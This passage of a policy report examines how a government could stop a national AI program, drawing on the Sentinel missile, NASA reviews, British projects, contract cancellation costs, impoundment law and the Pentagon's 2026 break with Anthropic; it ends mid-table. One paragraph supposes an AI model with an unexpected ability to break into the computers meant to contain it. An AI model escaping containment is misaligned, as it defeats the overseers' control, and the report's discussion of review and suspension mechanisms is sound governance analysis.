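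The law's definition of a major program also excludes any "highly sensitive classified program", so a government could exempt a national AI program by making it secret enough.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is building to replace the Minuteman III. The program passed Milestone B in September 2020 with an expected cost of about $77.7 billion and a first deployment planned for 2029. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37 percent, which put the program in critical breach.

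By July the Department of Defense put the cost of a "reasonably modified" Sentinel much higher, at $140.9 billion, up 81 percent. Without changes it would have cost about $160 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). Most of the increase was for silos and launch centers rather than the missile itself.

The 2020 review of the Sentinel missile program should have caught how immature the ground system's design was. William LaPlante, the under secretary who led the 2024 review, told reporters that the ground system had not even reached the level of a preliminary design when the program passed Milestone B (Department of Defense, *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision*, 2024). Officials could have held the program back in 2020, which would only have delayed it.

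LaPlante certified Sentinel on July 8, 2024. A Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the secretary of defense had delegated the decision to him. LaPlante was already the program's milestone decision authority.

Two of his five findings look weak. The law required him to find that Sentinel mattered more than the programs that would lose money to it, but the Air Force had not chosen those programs. Its vice chief of staff said the extra costs would fall mostly outside the five-year budget plan, so the choice could wait for the next Milestone B decision. The finding on alternatives also looks weak, because the reviewers judged all four or five options, including keeping Minuteman until about 2070 and using mobile missiles, against requirements the military had already set.

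John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman who opposes the program, complained that the review had not asked whether the country needs land-based missiles at their current level, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. That was a fair criticism of the process, but LaPlante was not free to settle the question, because Congress has required the Air Force by law since fiscal year 2017 to keep at least 400 of these missiles on alert. Congress repeated the requirement in the 2026 defense act, after the breach.

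LaPlante did withdraw the Sentinel missile program's Milestone B approval. The Air Force expected to need 18 to 24 months to restructure the program and set a new baseline. In February 2026 it moved the target for completing that work to the end of the year and put the first deployment in the early 2030s. Technical work on the missile and its ground systems continued throughout, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $4.6 billion for Sentinel for fiscal year 2027.

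The plan has changed a good deal since the certification. In October 2026 the Air Force gave notice that reusing the old silos "could not be carried forward" and that it would build new ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. The Air Force does not expect to finish the environmental study until spring 2028. General Dale White, who took over the program in late 2025, had told Congress that the new cost estimate would be ready in summer 2026, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that it was still not ready. In early December Northrop Grumman said the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027, according to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*.

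So the Pentagon certified that the cost estimate was reasonable, although it had made the estimate before choosing the present silos. If the new baseline is $140.9 billion for the same number of missiles, the next critical breach would begin at about $176 billion, 127 percent above the 2020 estimate.

### NASA, Britain and the Bush scorecards

NASA has a key decision point before each phase of a project. A review board drawn mostly from outside the project advises a senior NASA official, who decides whether the project continues. At Key Decision Point C, also called confirmation, NASA approves the final design work and commits to a cost and a launch date.

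Confirmation reviews have ended projects. In 2012 NASA refused to confirm GEMS, a small X-ray telescope, because it expected the mission to exceed its cost limit. Little of the hardware existed yet, and few people outside astronomy noticed.

Projects that pass confirmation face a second test, set by law. If development costs grow more than 30 percent, NASA must stop spending on the project after 18 months unless Congress reauthorizes it. But a new appropriation for the project counts as authorization, so Congress can rescue it through the yearly budget. The James Webb Space Telescope far exceeded the 30 percent limit. In 2009, NASA committed to a cost of about $5 billion. A House subcommittee voted to cancel the telescope in 2011, but Congress kept funding it. It launched in 2021 at a cost of nearly $10 billion and has worked very well.

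In July 2024, after a review, NASA cancelled VIPER, a rover built to look for ice on the Moon. Engineers had already assembled the rover, but its expected cost had risen by about 40 percent. In September 2025 NASA hired Blue Origin to deliver it to the Moon. This may have been a sensible use of finished hardware, but it also shows that a review can end a project without settling what happens to the hardware.

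Britain introduced gateway reviews in 2001. Experienced officials and consultants from outside a project spend a few days reviewing it at up to six points, from the first idea to the delivery of benefits, and report to the official responsible. They can recommend stopping the project, but ministers and the Treasury decide. Since 2013 the government has also published yearly confidence ratings for its major projects. A red rating means success appears "unachievable" unless something changes.

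In 2023 two sections of High Speed 2, a new railway, had red review ratings. The government kept the first, from London to Birmingham, which builders had been working on since 2020. That October it cancelled the second, from Birmingham to Crewe, along with the rest of the line to the north. The prime minister cited rising costs and changes in travel since the pandemic. Because both sections had the same rating, the progress of construction probably explains the different decisions better than the review does.

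The Bush administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool, introduced in 2002, graded federal programs. White House budget examiners and agency staff answered about 25 to 30 questions on each one. Results counted for half of the score, purpose and management for 20 percent each, and planning for 10 percent. In the first year, half of the 234 programs assessed were graded "results not demonstrated", usually because they lacked good measures, and only about 5 percent were graded "ineffective".

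In *Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (2006), John Gilmour and David Lewis compared the scores of those 234 programs with the funding changes the president proposed for 2004, accounting for each program's political support. Programs with higher scores tended to get larger proposed increases, though politics explained part of this. The link held only in departments traditionally associated with Democrats. In a companion article, *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, they found an effect for small and medium-sized programs but not for large ones.

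The design can't fully separate cause from effect, because the examiners who graded a program also helped set its proposed budget and may have graded with that in mind. The study also measured only the president's budget request. The administration rated a large block grant for city development "ineffective" and in 2005 proposed folding it into a smaller program, but Congress refused. Even Start, a family literacy program, also got the lowest grade but didn't lose its funding until 2011. A national AI program would be far larger than most programs Gilmour and Lewis studied, so a poor grade would probably have little effect on its budget.

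| System | Who decides | What a bad result leads to | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy | The secretary of defense, who can delegate | Termination, unless the secretary certifies the program | The program must end |
| NASA key decision points | A senior NASA official, and Congress after 30 percent cost growth | More work, conditions or cancellation | The project stays in its phase; after 30 percent growth, its spending must stop |
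| British gateway reviews | Ministers and the Treasury | Advice to the responsible official | The project continues |
| Program Assessment Rating Tool | The president for the request, Congress for the money | A low published grade | The program continues |

### Why the reviews end so few programs

The person who decides whether to cancel a program usually works for the organization that wants it. A presumption of termination has little effect if the only person who can set it aside wants the program to continue. The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* objects that the secretary can reinstate a program however large its overruns or delays. LaPlante had not approved Sentinel in 2020, so he had less to defend than his predecessors, but he still served a department that had promised to replace its missiles. ALPAC and Lighthill, whose reports led to the end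 of funding for early AI research, were by contrast outsiders who answered to the funders.

Optimistic baselines are a second cause. A low estimate helps a program pass its first review, and the real cost becomes clear after the contracts are signed. A 2017 RAND study of Air Force programs, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that programs with extreme cost growth had typically passed Milestone B too early. Nearly 40 percent of the breaches that GAO counted came after the decision to start production, when less could be changed.

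Reviewers who assess a program late can also be right to continue one that should never have been started. Suppose a system is worth 120 and has an estimated cost of 100. After the government has spent 60, reviewers find that the true total is 150. The system was not worth building at that price, but finishing it now costs another 90 and brings 120, so they are right to continue. This reasoning does not fit Sentinel well. The Air Force's acquisition chief said that none of the cost growth had happened yet, so nearly all the extra money could still be saved.

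For Sentinel, the finding that the program was "essential to national security" mattered more. The old missiles are wearing out, and GAO says the Air Force may have to operate them through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Once Congress had fixed the number of missiles and the military had fixed what they must do, the reviewers had few alternatives to a new missile. Supporters of a national AI program could narrow a review in the same way by defining the requirement as reaching AGI before China, which would rule out any smaller or slower program as an alternative.

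### The case for repair

Counting terminations may be an unfair test of milestone reviews, because managers who know that a review is coming may drop a bad idea early or fix problems that would have led to termination. A review that always prompted such repairs would be worth holding even if it never ended a program.

GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) concludes that Sentinel's cost breach gave the Air Force a chance to correct basic mistakes, such as an unfinished launch facility design and problems with design tools. In mid-2026 GAO still found problems with the program's cost, schedule and design, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. But the program has improved in one respect, because the Air Force has replaced plans for silos it could not build with plans for ones it may be able to.

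Britain's Universal Credit, which combined six welfare payments into one, is better evidence that reviews can help repair a program. In early 2013 government reviewers found that the program had no detailed plan for how it would work. The head of the review body took it over for about three months and started a redesign. The next published ratings listed the program as "reset" instead of giving it a color, so ministers avoided a red rating. The government wrote off tens of millions of pounds of software and finished years late, but the new system coped when nearly a million people applied in two weeks at the start of the pandemic.

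The fall in Nunn-McCurdy breaches, from an average of 5.7 a year to 2.4, might also mean that the law improved planning. But breaches could also have fallen because program managers can take steps to avoid reporting them, and because the Pentagon now runs some expensive projects under faster rules that the law does not cover. GAO's older figures suggest that the law did not improve planning, since 18 of the 47 programs breached more than once. However, some of those repeat breaches may reflect the same cost growth, counted a second time under the standard introduced in 2006.

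Better data could show whether programs that survive a review have been repaired or have merely continued. Researchers would need a list of every program that agencies proposed, including those dropped before the first review, and the reviewers' forecasts from the day of each decision, to compare with final cost and performance. They could also compare programs whose unit costs rose by slightly less than 25 percent, the threshold for a critical breach, with programs whose costs rose by slightly more. If the second group later did better, the review probably helped. But with about one critical breach a year, collecting enough cases would take decades, and managers who keep their numbers just under the threshold would distort the comparison.

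The difference matters less for an AI program than for a railway. Repairing a railway project gives the government the railway it wanted, but repairing an AI program's budget and schedule would only help the program reach its goal sooner, whether or not that goal was safe.

### Passing every test and still being dangerous

All these systems measure some mix of cost, schedule and performance. Some analysts want to abolish land-based missiles, which they think make an accidental nuclear war more likely, partly because no one can recall a missile after launch. Others reply that the missiles' quick response helps to deter an attack. None of the five Nunn-McCurdy findings covers this dispute, and Sentinel could finish on time and under budget without easing the critics' concern.

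An AI program could pass a milestone review even more easily. Its staff might finish a training run early, spend less than planned and produce a model that beat every performance target. But the model might be dangerous because of its unexpected ability, for example if it could break into the computers meant to contain it. Safety checkpoints during training would test for such abilities, but an ordinary milestone review would not. Officials who counted capability only as success would see the result as a reason to fund the next stage.

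## How does funding decide what it costs to stop?

A government that stops a program still has to deal with the commitments it made while the program was running. It may have already provided money for later years, or signed contracts that oblige it to pay for work it no longer wants. Officials usually make these commitments early to get a lower price or a faster result.

### Which public money is easiest to withhold

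A yearly appropriation is the easiest kind of funding to withhold, but a program can keep running on last year's money after lawmakers refuse more. Congress normally gives the Pentagon two years to commit research money, three for most equipment and five for ships.

Multiyear and advance appropriations let one Congress fund several later years. A multiyear appropriation is available immediately and lasts for more than a year, while an advance appropriation becomes available in a later year. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) describes advance appropriations as "legislatively locked-in". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, provided about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry over five years. Congress can take such money back only by passing another law, which the president can veto.

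Mandatory spending comes from laws other than the yearly appropriations acts. Social Security is the largest example, but Congress can pay for weapons this way too. Its 2025 budget law gave the Pentagon about $150 billion, most of it available until September 2029. If a new majority refused to pass a defense appropriation, the Pentagon could still spend that money.

Loans are even harder to withdraw. US budget rules count a loan's expected long-term cost rather than its full amount, so if officials expect to lose 10 percent, an appropriation of $1 billion can support $10 billion in lending. Once the borrower has the money, the government can get it back early only if the loan agreement allows it.

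An equity stake gives the government a share in the company's success. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants it had already awarded. It could sell those shares, but that would not stop any of Intel's work. If a government owned part of an AI developer, canceling the developer's contract would reduce the value of the government's shares.

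Classified budgets can contain several of these forms of funding, and secrecy makes all of them harder to withhold. Most members of Congress vote on such programs without knowing what they are. In 2004, newspapers reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice tried to end a secret spy satellite program whose expected cost had reached about $9.5 billion. Other committees kept funding it, and the senators who objected could not describe it in public. Officials reportedly cancelled it in 2007.

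### What the government owes its contractors

The government can terminate a contract for convenience even if the contractor is not at fault, as Fuentes, Roth and Sheffield explain in *What Government Contractors Need to Know* (2025). The agency needs only to decide that ending the contract is "in the Government's interest" (Congressional Research Service, *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience*, 2015). It can also end part of the work, or order a temporary stop while it decides.

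The termination liability covers work already done and the cost of closing down. According to GAO, closing down includes disposing of inventory, settling with subcontractors and some legal and accounting costs. The contractor has up to a year to submit its claim. The law firm Pillsbury explains that if the termination was lawful, the contractor can't recover the profit it would have made on the rest of the work. A private customer that broke a similar contract would often owe that profit.

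Multiyear contracts are more expensive to leave. The Pentagon may sign one contract for two to five years of purchases, although Congress still provides the money each year. If Congress refuses a year's money, the Pentagon has to renegotiate, suspend or end the contract. Ending it for all the remaining years is called cancellation, and the contractor can receive a cancellation charge for investments it expected to recover over the full term. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.103 Definitions* calls the maximum charge the cancellation ceiling.

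The cancellation ceiling depends partly on which costs the contract lets the contractor include. The law on multiyear contracts allows the cancellation charge to include one-time investments and the recurring costs of production. But both chambers' defense appropriations bills for 2026 would have excluded recurring manufacturing costs for units that Congress had not yet funded. For an AI program, a similar rule could let the charge cover the cost of preparing a data center but not the cost of running it in years that Congress had not funded.

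Someone also has to set aside money to cover the cost of cancelling. When an agency funds a contract in installments, the contractor normally has to do this, as NASA insisted in 2010. For a multiyear contract, the Pentagon can leave the cancellation charge out of its budget. If the ceiling on that charge exceeds $100 million, the Pentagon must notify Congress 30 days before signing, state how much of the charge it has not budgeted for, and assess the risk. After a cancellation, it can pay from the contract's own funds, from uncommitted money for buying similar items, or from a new appropriation. Cancelling a program without setting money aside can therefore take funds from another program, which gives that program's supporters a reason to oppose the cancellation.

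### A worked example

Suppose that a program spends 20 a year for five years, and the government considers stopping after year two. It would have spent another 60 by finishing. Its saving from stopping is:

saving = remaining spending − exit charge

The table assumes that the government pays the whole exit charge in year three.

| Terms of exit | Exit charge | Year-three spending, compared with continuing | Total saving |
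|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exit charge | 5 | 15 lower | 55 |
| Multiyear cancellation charge | 45 | 25 higher | 15 |
| Take-or-pay data center lease | 65 | 45 higher | −5 |

A take-or-pay lease makes the customer pay for an agreed amount of space or computing even if it uses none. If the customer also had to repay the loan that financed the building, for instance, breaking the lease could cost more than the program's remaining budget, making it more expensive to stop the program than to finish it.

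Under the multiyear contract, stopping saves 15 over the life of the program but costs 25 more in the next budget, which finance ministries care a great deal about. A minister could truthfully tell the legislature that the government can't afford to stop this year, even though stopping is cheaper overall.

These totals leave out the reason for stopping. If the government thinks continuing would do harm, it should weigh that harm against the extra cost of stopping. Even under the take-or-pay lease, stopping is worthwhile if the expected harm from continuing exceeds the expected benefit by more than 5.

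### Britain's two aircraft carriers

In July 2008 the British government signed a contract to build two aircraft carriers. A new government took office in May 2010 and began looking for defense cuts. On October 19, the prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that he would build both ships because "even cancelling the second carrier would cost more". He said BAE Systems, the main shipbuilder, had confirmed this in writing. BBC News' *Cost of aircraft carrier contracts revealed* (2010) put the cost at £5.2 billion for two ships and almost £5.5 billion for one.

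The National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* (2011), by the auditors who examine government spending for Parliament, reached a different result. It used Ministry of Defence estimates from June 2010, four months before Cameron spoke. Cancelling the second ship would have avoided £1 billion in construction costs and created £800 million in liabilities. Cancelling both would have avoided £3.6 billion and created £2.4 billion in liabilities:

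one ship: £1.0 billion − £0.8 billion = £0.2 billion saved

both ships: £3.6 billion − £2.4 billion = £1.2 billion saved

Cameron's claim was wrong on these figures, though cancelling one ship would have saved only about 4 percent of the cost of building two. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the parliamentary committee on public spending, said Cameron had not told the full story (Hodge, 2011, *Statement from PAC Chair on NAO report on Aircraft Carriers*). BAE had an interest in a high estimate, but it may also have counted costs that the ministry left out.

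The claim looks stronger over a shorter period. In September 2010 the ministry estimated that cancelling the second ship would add £797 million to its total spending on carriers and their aircraft over four years, the period for which the government was setting budgets, but save £440 million over ten. Cancelling both ships and delaying the new aircraft would save £6.3 billion over ten years but cost an extra £2.4 billion in the first year. The ministry concluded that cancellation was feasible but unaffordable in the short term. Its senior officials and military chiefs had agreed that, if the budget was cut as deeply as they expected, they would rather lose both carriers than the navy's landing ships or many more of its destroyers and frigates.

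The builders cut the first steel for the second carrier in May 2011, seven months after Cameron said it was too expensive to cancel. The termination terms in the construction contract were typical of large defense contracts. But in July 2009 the ministry had signed a 15-year agreement with BAE that guaranteed about £230 million of shipbuilding and support work a year. If orders fell short, the ministry had to pay to keep the shipyards' key skills and facilities. The auditors noted that older pricing rules already made the ministry bear much of the cost of idle yards, so the agreement did not create all of this liability.

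The threat of job losses also made cancellation harder. BAE's chief executive warned Cameron that without the second ship the company would close three yards and cut more than 5,000 jobs, according to UPI's *BAE told London not to ax carrier* (2010). Officials estimated that cancelling both ships could eliminate about 10,000 jobs, or 2,000 to 3,000 if the yards got other naval work. These figures came from Cabinet papers that the government at first refused to show the auditors. After reading the papers, the National Audit Office concluded in November 2011 that the decision had been "well informed", though it did not withdraw its estimate of the savings.

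The decision to finish the second ship is defensible, because Britain got another carrier for about £200 million more than cancelling it would have cost. Both ships are now in service. But by 2010 the government no longer had a cheap way to reconsider whether it needed them. Delay had also been expensive. In 2008 the ministry slowed work on the carriers to save £450 million in the short term, which added £1.56 billion to their total cost.

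### Data centers that someone else pays for

An AI program could make a similar commitment mostly outside the government's budget. It could rent computing from a company that leases a data center from investors and buys electricity under a long contract. The budget would show the price of the computing but not the leases and loans behind it.

Private companies already make commitments of this kind. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion in outside financing for a data center in Louisiana. Meta's initial lease lasted only four years, but it promised investors a capped payment if it left in the first 16 years and the site had lost too much value. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that the owner planned to restart. A national program with a similar power contract might need its legal authority renewed several times before the contract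 ended.

US budget rules partly address this problem. An agency that signs an ordinary lease generally has to set aside the full rent or, if it can cancel the lease, the first year's rent plus the cancellation charge. The rule applies only to the government's own leases. If a contractor signs the lease, the government owes the landlord nothing directly. But the contractor may ask for a guaranteed minimum purchase to cover its rent, and federal cost rules can let it claim rent on an unexpired lease in a termination settlement. A contractor with large debts could also ask for a rescue, which the government would find hard to refuse if it relied on the contractor for other work.

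Data centers have an advantage over warships because many companies can use them. British officials decided they could not count on selling a carrier, but another tenant might take over a data center lease at little cost to the government if there were enough demand at the time. If the government stopped its program because it thought training large models had become too dangerous, it might restrict private training too. Demand for data centers could then fall just when the government needed a new tenant.

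Before approving a computing contract, Congress could require a schedule showing the cost of cancelling in each quarter, including any lease or power costs that the contractor could pass on. It could then cap the total and require the agency to hold enough money to pay it. Contractors would charge more for a contract that is cheap to cancel, but Congress would at least know the price before approving it.

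### The case for stable funding

A contractor that expects five years of work can train staff, improve its factory and buy parts in bulk. The Pentagon often estimates that multiyear contracts will save between 5 and 10 percent, but there is little evidence that it achieves those savings. Pentagon cost analysts found savings of 2 to 8 percent on four aircraft programs, but GAO reported in 2008 that the Pentagon made little effort to check results. The cancellation charge helps produce the savings because it gives the contractor confidence that the government will not cancel.

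Stable funding might help an AI program even more. Cloud companies charge less for longer commitments, and a researcher with an offer from a private laboratory may not want a job that depends on next year's budget. A program that keeps losing experienced people could also become less safe.

The discount still has to be large enough to justify the loss of flexibility. In the worked example, suppose the multiyear contract lowers the price by 10 percent, or 2 a year, but raises the exit charge from 5 to 45. If the program finishes, the government saves 10. If it stops after year two, the government has saved 4 on the price but pays 40 more to leave, so it loses 36. The contract is worth signing only if the chance of stopping is below about 22 percent. With a 5 percent discount, the limit is about 12 percent. The invented program at the start of this report had a 30 percent chance of turning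 out badly, which is above both limits.

The law on multiyear contracts also requires a more predictable purchase than AGI. The Pentagon must expect a stable need and a stable design, without excessive technical risk, and must use a fixed price. The proposed multiyear authority for an AGI program would probably have to relax some of these conditions. Congress did something similar in 1997, when it let the Navy buy four submarines under one contract before construction of the first had begun. The Congressional Research Service notes that such "block buy" contracts are less likely to carry cancellation penalties. Congress must approve each one separately, but no permanent law sets conditions for them, and they can run for more than five years.

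A government could also promise researchers several years of salary, or generous severance, while keeping its computing contracts short. Computing is likely to be the larger expense, so this would give staff much of the stability they want without making the program very expensive to cancel.

### When a president stops the money alone

A president can stop work faster than Congress can, but stopping a contract is a different power from withholding an appropriation. If an agency terminates a contract for convenience, it normally still has to spend the money on the purpose Congress chose, perhaps by hiring another contractor. Refusing to spend appropriated money is called impoundment.

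Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars on programs he opposed. Under the act, a president can ask Congress to rescind, or take back, an appropriation. The president can withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress doesn't agree, the agency must release the money. The president can also delay spending for a few practical reasons, such as an unforeseen event, but not because he opposes the program.

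The Trump administration tested these limits in 2025. It ended most of the large contracts at USAID, the foreign aid agency. In July, Congress agreed to rescind about $9 billion, mostly for foreign aid. In late August the president asked Congress to rescind another $4.9 billion, which would expire on September 30, before the 45 days were up. GAO considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued, partly because the act probably did not allow the private groups that sued to enforce it that way. That year GAO also found that the administration had illegally withheld money from other programs, including Head Start, which serves young children from poor families.

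The disputes continued in 2026. In February a federal judge ordered the administration to release money for a rail tunnel under the Hudson River, after a freeze of several months had stopped construction.

A president who can do this could cancel an AI program, but could also cut its safety testing and keep the rest, or threaten a company's contract to win a political favor. The president could restart the program just as easily. For a cancellation to be accountable, the person who orders it needs clear legal authority and has to give reasons that Congress and the courts can check. The decision should also hold until someone with the authority to reverse it does so openly.

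Careless cancellation can be expensive as well. Pillsbury reports that contractors were considering whether the mass terminations of 2025 had breached their contracts, especially where there was no evidence that the responsible officials had assessed each termination independently. A contractor that proves a breach can recover lost profits, which it could not do after a lawful termination.

Speed would still matter if a danger appeared during a training run. Congress could let the president suspend spending on training immediately, for stated safety reasons, while money for security and safety testing continued. Under the 1974 act, spending resumes if Congress does nothing. Congress could reverse that default for safety suspensions, so that training resumed only after a vote. But the president could veto a bill to resume, and would need the support of just over a third of one chamber to keep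 the program suspended. Congress could limit that power by ending each suspension with the fiscal year, when it would have to decide on the program's next appropriation anyway.

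## Would limits on contractor concentration make a program easier to stop?

A government that depends on one company's systems may be reluctant to end its contracts, even if it has set aside the money to do so. Limiting contractor concentration, a program's dependence on a few firms, should make each firm easier to replace. But spreading the work also gives more companies, workers and legislators a reason to defend the program, which could make the program as a whole harder to stop.

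Suppose switching AI suppliers would cost a government 30. Its current supplier could then charge almost 30 extra at the next renewal before switching became cheaper. If another company already had working systems and switching cost only 5, the supplier could charge less than 5 extra. A government that wanted to stop altogether would not pay to switch, but it would lose the use of the technology, and having more suppliers would not reduce that loss.

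### Counting firms and places

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If three firms have 70, 20 and 10 percent of a program's spending, the index is:

70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400

For four firms with equal shares, it is:

4 × 25² = 2,500

A single firm with all the work would score 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so even four equal suppliers, which would score 2,500, exceed the threshold.

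The index leaves out suppliers that the firms have in common. If all four equal firms buy their chips from one company, the index for chips is 10,000. If three of them also rent computing from the same cloud company and the fourth uses another, the index for cloud computing is 75² + 25², or 6,250. The chip example is realistic, because TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those of competing designers. A cap on each AI developer's share would not reduce their dependence on a common supplier.

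The same formula can measure geographic concentration, using each state's share of the program's jobs. The two measures can differ widely. One prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract, may have suppliers in almost every state. The government then couldn't easily replace the company, and many legislators would have reason to defend the program. Several firms working in one region would be easier to replace, and the program would have fewer defenders in the legislature. A few determined legislators can still resist, as members from Alabama and Texas did when NASA slowed Constellation.

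### Fewer defense companies

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) describes how American arms makers merged after the Cold War. The number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015, according to Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022). Over about three decades, the number of tactical missile makers fell from 13 to three, fixed-wing aircraft makers from eight to three, and satellite makers from eight to four. These are rough measures, and Acquisition Talk's *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) questions how people usually judge competition.

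The Sentinel missile shows how such mergers can limit a government's choices. In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought one of the two American makers of large solid rocket motors. Boeing, its only rival for the missile, withdrew in 2019 and complained that it could not compete fairly. Lockheed Martin then tried to buy the other motor maker, Aerojet Rocketdyne, but dropped the deal in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued (Heritage Foundation, 2022). When Sentinel's expected cost jumped in 2024, the Pentagon had no second company ready to take over.

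But consolidation did not prevent the military from cancelling weapons. The Army ended about twice as many major programs in the decade after 2000 as in the one before, even though there were fewer large contractors. This suggests that a handful of big firms can't block cancellation. It doesn't show that consolidation made cancellation easier, because military spending also rose in that decade.

### A supplier in every state

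Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter is the best-known case of widely spread subcontracting. The company has long advertised the program's jobs state by state, and in 2014 it claimed 125,000 of them in 46 states. William Hartung, a critic of military spending, checked the claim in *Promising the Sky* (2014) and put the number at 50,000 to 60,000. Texas and California had more than half of the jobs, and 11 states had fewer than a dozen each. The program may therefore have less support than a map of its suppliers suggests, although a legislator looking at the map might not realize that.

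The F-35 survived a critical cost breach in 2010. Its suppliers may have helped it survive, but three branches of the US military and several allies were also counting on it to replace old aircraft.

The B-1 bomber is a stronger case for the political value of spreading work. Its maker, Rockwell, had suppliers in 48 states. President Carter cancelled production in 1977, but test flights continued and President Reagan revived the bomber in 1981. Richard Fleisher's *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senatorial Voting on the B-1 Bomber* (1985) found that ideology affected senators' votes much more than the money going to their states. That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because when almost every state gets some of the work, a comparison between states may miss the effect of spreading it so widely.

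Broad subcontracting also failed to save the F-22 fighter. Lockheed said the program supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more of the planes. President Obama had threatened a veto, and the government was buying more F-35s from Lockheed. That spring, the company had accepted the decision to end F-22 purchases. Concentrating work in one firm may have made the F-22 easier to stop, because Lockheed had other government work to protect.

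An AI program might have fewer local defenders than a fighter aircraft program, since a data center needs few workers once construction ends. To keep the number of defenders low, a government could choose sites for their power supply and security rather than spread them around to win votes.

### Four contracts, one model

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Pentagon would pay the full amounts only if it used all its options. The awards were meant to bring advanced AI, including agents that carry out multistep tasks, into many kinds of military work, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*.

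Each company had a quarter of the total contract ceiling, so the index was 2,500. But Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, later admitted to reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". That model was Anthropic's Claude, the first from a leading AI company on classified government networks. Measured by use in classified work, the index would have been close to 10,000.

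The four companies were not fully separate either. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, announced that Google's award covered cloud services as well as AI. Military analysts also used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a data platform owned by another contractor, Palantir. A list of the Pentagon's direct contracts would not have shown that dependence.

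### Could either side walk away?

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special government policy and in September demanded access for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA). Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon refused to let a contractor set even those limits.

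On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so. He then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which kept defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Days earlier, he had proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. That would have prevented Anthropic from freely withdrawing. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the judge found the designation inconsistent with the earlier proposal.

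The Pentagon took longer than planned to stop using Claude. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several described its use through Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). On October 5 the Pentagon said it had stopped, a little over seven months after the announcement and more than a month past its deadline.

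Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that these systems are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but the war with Iran began the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and officials may have been reluctant to change a working tool during the war.

The courts agreed that the Pentagon could change suppliers but disagreed on whether it could label Anthropic a risk. In August Judge Rita Lin found one designation illegal retaliation for the company's criticism. She left the government free to choose its AI vendor, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that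 used Claude. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the appeals court noted reports that its valuation had passed $900 billion. A shipyard that sells only to the navy is much less able to refuse the navy's terms.

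The Pentagon changed suppliers and kept using AI. It signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and some military departments used OpenAI's tools more. A company's refusal on safety grounds might slow a program that depends on it, but it will do little if several rivals are ready to accept the work. Contractors therefore become a weaker check on a dangerous program as their number grows, though an elected government may reasonably want to limit their power to stop its programs.

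Contractors may also become less willing to object. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Changing supplier | Stopping the program | Main cost |
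|---|---|---|---|
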